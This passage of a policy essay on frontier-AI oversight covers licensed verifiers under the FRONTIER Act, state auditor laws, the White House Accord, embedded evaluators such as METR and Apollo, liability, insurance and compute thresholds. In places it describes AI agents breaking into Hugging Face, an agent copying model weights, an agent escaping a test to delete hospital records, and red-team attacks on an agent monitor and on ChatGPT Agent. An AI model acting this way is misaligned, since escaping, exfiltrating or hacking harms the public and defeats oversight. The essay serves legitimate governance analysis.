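Hadfield and Clark base their argument on two weaknesses in current regulation. Legislators and officials struggle to turn goals such as safety or fairness into technical requirements quickly enough, which they call a technical deficit. Governments then leave the detail to industry and to standards bodies outside government, which creates a democratic deficit. Hadfield and Clark want publicly accountable institutions to decide how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, because that is a choice about values.

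Under their proposal, the government chooses the outcome and private regulators work out how to reach it. In banking, for example, the government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent payments that a bank's AI may approve. Private regulators would get licences by showing that their methods keep banks below that rate, and every bank would have to hire a licensed regulator. A regulator might require its banks to let its software sample their transactions automatically. The government would audit the regulators against the maximum fraud rate and could revoke the licence of any that failed.

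Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of checking, which they think governments are unlikely to develop. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, and one country could accept tests done for another. They do not claim that the model suits every case. Clark's employer is one of the companies that would have to buy the service, so he has an interest in how the market works.

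### Why a verifier might be lenient

A developer that must buy verification will compare verifiers. Suppose two licensed verifiers each charge $2 million. One wants six more weeks of work on a model's safeguards before it will approve them, while the other is already satisfied. If the model would earn $20 million a week, choosing the stricter verifier would cost the developer $120 million in lost revenue, far more than any discount on the fee could offset. The stricter verifier loses the customer, and its competitors learn that strictness was the reason.

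In a regulatory market, the government would audit the verifiers too, so a verifier tempted to be lenient would have to weigh the extra profit against the chance of losing its licence. If leniency brings in $3 million a year and the licence is worth $20 million in future profits, leniency becomes unprofitable once the government has more than a 15 percent chance each year of catching it.

Whether the government can reach 15 percent depends on how often failures become visible. A lenient bank regulator would soon have clients with unusually high fraud rates. AI catastrophes would be much rarer. If a lenient verifier's approval raised the risk of disaster to 2 percent a year, a government that waited for the disaster would detect the leniency about once in 50 years, and only after the harm was done. Officials would have to check the verifiers' work in advance, for example by repeating a sample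 of their tests. That takes fewer people than testing every model, but they need the same skills, and the government's shortage of such people was a reason to use private verifiers.

A threat to revoke a licence is also less credible when there are few verifiers. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms audited most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors had evidence that one of them, KPMG, had promoted fraudulent tax shelters. They settled for $456 million instead of indicting the firm, reportedly in part because they feared losing another auditor. Officials would face a similar problem if revoking a lenient verifier's licence left its clients with nobody to assess them.

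### Three tiers of developer

The main attempt to write this model into federal law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, two from each party. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. The July text would impose greater duties on larger developers.

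| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework that the company must follow; an annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
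| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | A continuing adequacy review by a licensed verifier |

The compliance audit follows the Illinois law closely, and the auditor does not need a licence, but it is stronger in two ways. The auditor gets access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, so a developer would find it hard to refuse interviews or tests. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored the duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

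The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. That could stop companies from complying with the law through vague promises, as they can in California and New York, but the bill does not specify how strict those requirements must be.

### The adequacy review, step by step

A firm seeking a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will keep up with new technology and how it will get developers to correct weaknesses. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

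A very large developer would then choose a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including models in internal use. Suppose the verifier finds that the developer's monitoring would miss an AI agent that was copying the company's own model weights. The process would run like this:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot bury it. The report recommends stronger monitoring.
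2. Within 14 days, the developer describes to the verifier what it has done or plans to do.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The verifier must report at least every six months. If a new ability or a change to the model invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must disclose this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after an incident or to check whether a finding can be reproduced. These provisions address much of the complaint that annual audits go out of date, and they give the government a way to catch a lenient verifier before a disaster.

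The rules on revocation also encourage verifiers to be candid about weaknesses. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, but not if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The drawback is that verifiers may recommend every conceivable fix to protect themselves, and the serious warnings could get lost among the rest.

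The bill's weak point is enforcement against a developer that refuses to act. The penalties in this part of the bill cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying access or misleading the Under Secretary, but they do not clearly cover a developer that truthfully reports that it will do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap, but the phrase appears among the rules for verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools to push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

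Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. Under the July text, developers and verifiers must keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years, but they have no general duty to log what AI agents do or why managers approved a release. A verifier that arrived after an incident might find that nobody had kept the relevant logs. The Under Secretary could add a logging duty to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

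### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Act would let a model go ahead unless the Secretary intervened, whereas Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require a review before every release.

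The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning if the danger left no time for one. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

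These are strong powers. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so a company could lose its main product for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, at much the same level as in the state laws. To use these powers after the Hugging Face break-in, the Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could soon do far worse.

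In exchange, developers would gain some protection from improvised government restrictions. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials repeated June's export directive against Anthropic and relied substantially on that ground, the company could ask a court to strike down the new directive.

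### Preemption, support and prospects

Preemption has been more divisive than the verifiers. The bill grew out of a discussion draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

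The July bill covered a narrower subject but set no time limit. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would have kept their general laws, so Bonta could still have brought his suit against OpenAI. State attorneys general who opted in would also have received the federal reports and could have sued for the federal penalties.

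Industry groups argue that one national rulebook is cheaper than 50. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and most of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. It is also weak support for this clause, because it covers state AI laws in general, while the clause applies only to rules on catastrophic risk from developers.

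On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let stronger state laws stand. That met Haworth's objection but removed much of what industry wanted. States may also pass stronger laws, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, as Lau and colleagues report.

The bill has lost its Republican lead because of the change, at least for now. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three serious frontier bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. In July, by contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) described the original as the strongest federal proposal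 so far.

OpenAI and Fathom support the bill. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that transparency and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The bill, like Gottheimer's, will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first.

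### California regulates the auditors first

California has begun by regulating who may audit AI, through SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires any developer to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both measures.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. AB 1405, also in California, began as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would take public reports of misconduct. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but does not license the auditors. A developer could in principle meet its duty in Illinois by using an auditor that California had vetted. This would combine required audits with licensed auditors, the two parts of a regulatory market, without a federal law.

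A state that vets auditors before requiring audits may avoid poor audits that are hard to challenge later. But audit firms will not hire scarce specialists just because a state register lists them. They need customers, and in California those must come from other states' laws, the White House's request that developers hire external auditors, or buyers and insurers who ask for proof.

### What an audited developer gets

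Developers might volunteer for verification if it gave them protection in court. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have given a developer with a certified model a stronger legal defence if someone sued over an injury. Such an offer could create a market for verification without a mandate, and it would reward companies for paying attention to safety before an accident. But it would also shift the cost of a lenient verifier's mistake onto the injured person and give developers another reason to look for the verifier most likely to approve their models.

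The FRONTIER Act's July text contains no such shield for developers. A developer could show a court its favourable reports as evidence of care, but the court would not have to accept them. The text does shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by their wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be protected.

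Without protection from lawsuits, few firms would become verifiers, because a single catastrophe could cost far more than a verifier would earn in its lifetime. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the pressures that keep financial auditors careful. With that threat removed, nearly all the pressure on a verifier has to come from the Under Secretary, who may hesitate to revoke the licence of one of only a few verifiers.

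### Too few verifiers, and the burden on small developers

In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties in technology, surveyed the year's plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). CDT accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it finds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still "notoriously difficult" to build, and that experts hardly agree on the main risks or how they might arise.

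Under the FRONTIER Act's licensing test, an applicant's plan must be adequate to ensure acceptable risk. An Under Secretary who applied the test strictly might conclude that no plan passes, because nobody yet has methods that good. Very large developers would then face no adequacy review, since their duty begins a year after the first licence goes to a verifier with capacity to take a client. If the Under Secretary applied the test loosely, a licence would imply more confidence than the science supports.

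Supporters reply that waiting for mature methods would also delay the firms that might develop them. Fathom argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, while a testing method written into law would stay fixed. The July text would let verifiers subcontract specialised work, so a small group with expertise only in biological weapons could take part. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number of verifiers and their capacity. These answers are reasonable if the government is willing to license a few firms provisionally and drop those that fall behind, but the bill does not provide for a provisional licence.

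The objection about small developers is weaker against this bill than against regulatory markets in general. If every AI company had to hire a private regulator, a start-up would pay about as much as a giant for some checks. Under this bill, only companies with billions in revenue and spending would need a licensed verifier. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The drawback is that a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would escape the adequacy review.

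### Who decides what risk is acceptable

In Hadfield and Clark's model, the government chooses the values and the private regulator supplies the technique. The FRONTIER Act blurs that division because it defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both, but provides no method for comparing them.

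Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes the test. Better safeguards might cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the expected loss to $1 billion, but the developer would not need them to pass. The test therefore allows more danger from more useful models. The bill also does not address the fact that the people who bear the danger may not be those who get the benefits.

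A verifier could use a stricter method, such as one that gives extra weight to deaths or irreversible harm. The Under Secretary would have to approve the method and could consult expert panels and set minimum rules for every assessment, so a public official would share responsibility for the decision. But the Under Secretary would be approving technical plans from several firms, each with its own way of weighing lives against economic gains, and a developer could choose among those firms.

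Congress could reduce this problem by setting a limit itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one severe core accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough to show that a model meets such a limit. Even so, a rough public limit would make verifiers argue about whether a model met it, and fewer would decide for themselves how much danger the public should accept.

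### Capture and protected incumbents

CDT also calls for careful regulatory design, and warns of capture and of rules that protect established companies. Capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is meant to control. A licensed verifier would be exposed to capture because it might have only three or four possible customers, would depend on them for income, and would recruit from the same small group of experts. The July text requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry, yet the industry would pay for every mandatory assessment.

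Established developers would start with better contacts among testers, as they would under government approval. Verifiers would also probably build their methods around how those companies work, so a newcomer with a different approach might have to copy them to pass, even if its own safeguards were better. Existing verifiers could lobby for licensing conditions that keep out their own competitors.

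The bill tries to keep verifiers independent through disclosure of their funding, conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports in which Congress's auditors assess their independence. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive the assessment reports, so a federal official could not hide a bad one to protect a developer. These measures would not stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers to developers or limit how long a verifier may work with the same developer, but the July text requires neither.

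## The case for voluntary commitments, liability and insurance

Licensed verifiers, mandatory audits and public regulators all require new laws. Those who favour voluntary commitments think that developers, courts and insurers can control most of the danger under existing law, and that governments should add duties only where this approach fails.

### Why new mandates might do harm

Developers know their own systems best. Their engineers can fix a flaw in a safeguard the day they find it, while an agency may need months to change a rule. A rule written for this year's models may also direct effort at the wrong danger next year. Companies have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, which would drive away customers and might put them out of business.

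Mandates also have drawbacks. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, accept that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out and harm American competitiveness. A country that acts alone slows its own developers but not foreign ones. An automated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a plan in keeping with these concerns, which would create no new regulatory bodies and would preempt state AI laws.

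Voluntary cooperation has helped find security flaws in AI products. In July 2025 OpenAI let CAISI's testers attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, although no law required it to admit them or publish what they found. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent. The attack succeeded about half the time and could have let a criminal take over the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

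In that case, however, OpenAI's interests matched the public's because the flaw endangered its own customers. A developer has less reason to spend money on safety when the harm would fall on strangers, or when another month of testing would let a rival launch first. Mitch and colleagues cite competitive pressure as a reason to question whether self-regulation is adequate.

### The White House Accord

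On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the name Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, or any Chinese developer.

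Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

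The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The external auditor determines whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so this is close to a compliance audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

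On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a softer promise. The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before setting the standards the auditors need. If a company asks its auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be checking its own work.

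A company that ignored the Accord's commitments would break no new law, since the Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A breach could still have legal consequences if it made one of the company's public statements false. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers, as Bonta is trying to do in his suit against OpenAI. Investors in Google, Meta or Nvidia could sue over a false claim that affected the share price. These routes work best against precise statements. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would be in trouble, but a court would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust", as the Accord calls for.

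### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something more demanding. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic would do this without waiting for others. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

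Amodei wrote that companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route" because passing laws takes time, as quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. The choice drew criticism because Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators said embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

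On 15 October Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its earlier risk reports. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

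Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, before it had employee-like access, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is good evidence for the voluntary approach.

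OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations, described in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines one training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
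- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's position under its terms with OpenAI is far from an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish something it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. However, Apollo may say when OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

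None of the four has access to the company's internal messages, and thezvi notes that none is assigned the job Amodei put first, which is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI had recently fired Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to "quietly walk back".

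Limited access can still be useful. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. But OpenAI chose which system they could attack and could have declined the exercise.

### Promises kept, weakened and dropped

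In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI developers, including commitments on outside testing and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. Companies may do more than they disclose, so the scores probably understate their conduct, but the public could not have known whether they kept a promise without that disclosure.

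In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in charge of that work less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The promise was originally part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

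That argument is reasonable, but it implies that competition can defeat a voluntary promise just when the company has the most to lose by keeping it. The change was at least public, and two months later Anthropic held back Mythos, so a weaker promise did not make the company reckless. Critics can answer that a decision to be careful in April binds nobody the following year. California's SB 53 helps a little, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks until they change them.

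Coordinating the promises would ease the pressure, and Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress. But competitors that agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law, and he acknowledges that some forms of coordination "will require government support". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

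Companies outside the agreements would remain a problem. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model v3.2 in December 2025, the model's documentation mentioned no safety testing before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have tested the model without reporting it. The model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, according to the article, but nobody could have withdrawn the published weights if it had been.

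### How a victim would sue

Liability adds a consequence that voluntary commitments lack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test, breaks into a hospital's network and deletes its records, and a patient dies because her doctors cannot see that she is allergic to a drug.

Her family would probably sue the developer for negligence under state law. They would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, that its carelessness caused her death, and that the death caused losses a court can compensate. The developer might reply that it could not have foreseen a death in a hospital it had never dealt with, or that the hospital should have kept backups. If a criminal had directed the agent, the developer would blame the criminal.

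Safety frameworks and outside evaluations matter for the second point. Before trial, the family's lawyers could demand the developer's test records and emails. If its staff had warned that the test environment was insecure, or if every rival isolated such tests better, a jury could conclude that the company had been careless. A lawsuit can reveal information that a disclosure law leaves confidential, though often years after the harm.

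The family might also argue that the model was a defective product, which in some cases can spare them from proving carelessness. American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence. It compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

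Supporters favour liability because it doesn't require officials to predict the danger. A developer pays for the harm it carelessly causes, including harm that no safety framework mentions, and can choose the cheapest way of preventing it. California considered giving developers of certified models a stronger defence against liability claims, which would have weakened their incentive to prevent harm.

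### Harm larger than a company can pay

The incentive is also too weak for disasters that cause more damage than the developer can pay for. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer has only $50 billion to pay victims, its own expected payment is $5 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the chance of disaster would save society $50 million on average but save the developer only $2.5 million, so a developer that considered only its liability would not buy it.

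A high share price does not solve this, because it depends on future profits that a catastrophe would probably end. A bad enough disaster would also leave no court to hear the case.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposed making companies pay for such risks in advance, when smaller accidents happen. Courts would add punitive damages when an accident resulted from the same kind of failure that could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. Suppose the model above also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident of that kind. The company's resources leave $95 million of the expected catastrophic harm uncovered, so the court would award $950 million in punitive damages after the accident, since a tenth of $950 million is $95 million. If the safeguard also halved the chance of the accident,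 it would save the developer about $50 million, and the developer would buy it.

American law makes this difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, while Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and this one would be 95 times. The jury would need to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, and nobody can yet do that reliably. The award would also be useless if a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first. Weil would also treat the training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

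Compulsory insurance would give victims a source of compensation and make developers pay for risk every year. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. The United States has a similar system for nuclear power. The operator of a large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. The pool draws on more than 90 reactors, at up to roughly $166 million each. Five AI developers paying the same amount would raise less than $1 billion.

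Cristian Trout's 2024 paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes making the government the insurer of last resort for AI risks that no private insurer can carry. Developers would pay it fees based on how dangerous a panel of experts, including the developers themselves, judged their models to be. The fees would be mandatory and set by a public body, so the scheme is far from leaving the matter to companies and courts.

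### What insurers cover and check

The policies on sale by early 2026 covered more ordinary losses. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, has covered AI models that perform worse than their sellers promised. Armilla, a Canadian company working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for mistakes by chatbots and other AI tools in 2025. Armilla tests a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the model later does much worse than in that test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, wrote its own standard for AI agents, tests whether customers' agents meet it, and offers up to $50 million in cover.

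These insurers do some of an auditor's work and lose money if they do it badly, which gives them a better incentive than a fixed fee would. But they mostly insure businesses that build products on models or use them. Testing whether a customer-service agent invents refund policies provides little evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

Other insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by adding standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover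 of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a thousandth of the $1 trillion disaster in the example.

### Government purchasing and industry certification

RAND's study examines two ways to make developers' promises more binding without regulating every company. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They focus on protecting models from theft, misuse and tampering, so their conclusions apply less directly to a model that escapes on its own.

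The government could choose to buy AI only from authorised developers. An official would classify the intended use as high, medium or low impact, and the developer would submit a security plan, pass a third-party assessment and accept regular scans and renewals. The government could suspend the authorisation of a company that fell short. The scheme would extend a programme that already approves cloud services for federal agencies, and the White House could start it through purchasing rules, without a new act of Congress.

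Procurement conditions affect only companies that want federal business, and overly strict conditions would drive some of them away. The administration can also use them for whatever purpose it chooses. The plan summarised in Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) would have required frontier models bought by the government to reflect "objective truth", a condition that concerns political bias rather than safety.

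The other option is a consortium of developers that certifies its members. A company would register its model, assess itself and undergo an outside audit. A committee would then decide whether to list the company in a public registry, and could suspend or remove it later. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its rules. The meetings promised in the Accord could grow into such a consortium.

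Mitch and colleagues rate the options as follows, on judgment rather than measurement.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
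| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

A consortium might attract better compliance than its rating suggests, because companies tend to respect rules they understand and helped to write. But it would also need to keep its members, which is easiest if it asks little of them. Mitch and colleagues think government-led standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophes, and that lighter arrangements make more sense if the risk is modest.

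## Which developers and models should be covered

The White House Accord applies to six companies because their leaders signed it. A law needs a general test, preferably one that a company can apply to itself before it starts training a model. The EU and the American states chose a compute threshold, and the states added a revenue test.

### Why laws count arithmetic

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the first full defence of using training compute to decide which models oversight should cover. Training a model with more compute generally reduces its errors in predicting data, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous because attackers can achieve more with them and more people depend on them. Each step has exceptions, so Heim and Koessler call training compute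 a "very crude proxy for risk".

Supporters of a training compute threshold still prefer it because a developer can estimate compute before training, when it can't yet test the model's abilities or count its users. A company about to use tens of thousands of chips for months has to plan the run anyway, and if it expects to cross the threshold, it can protect the weights from the first day.

Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could make a model score badly on one benchmark without making it much less capable, but with a given training method it cannot use less compute without losing abilities. If the developer rents its chips, their owner can confirm how much compute it used without seeing the model's design. This check is not available when a developer owns its data centres, as xAI does.

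A compute threshold also exempts developers with little money. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, which is more than most start-ups and universities could spend on one model.

Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve only as an "initial filter". Crossing it would oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. They compared this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires an online platform to assess the risks it creates once it has 45 million monthly users.

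### Two training runs and the laws they trigger

A developer can estimate its training compute by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 35 percent:

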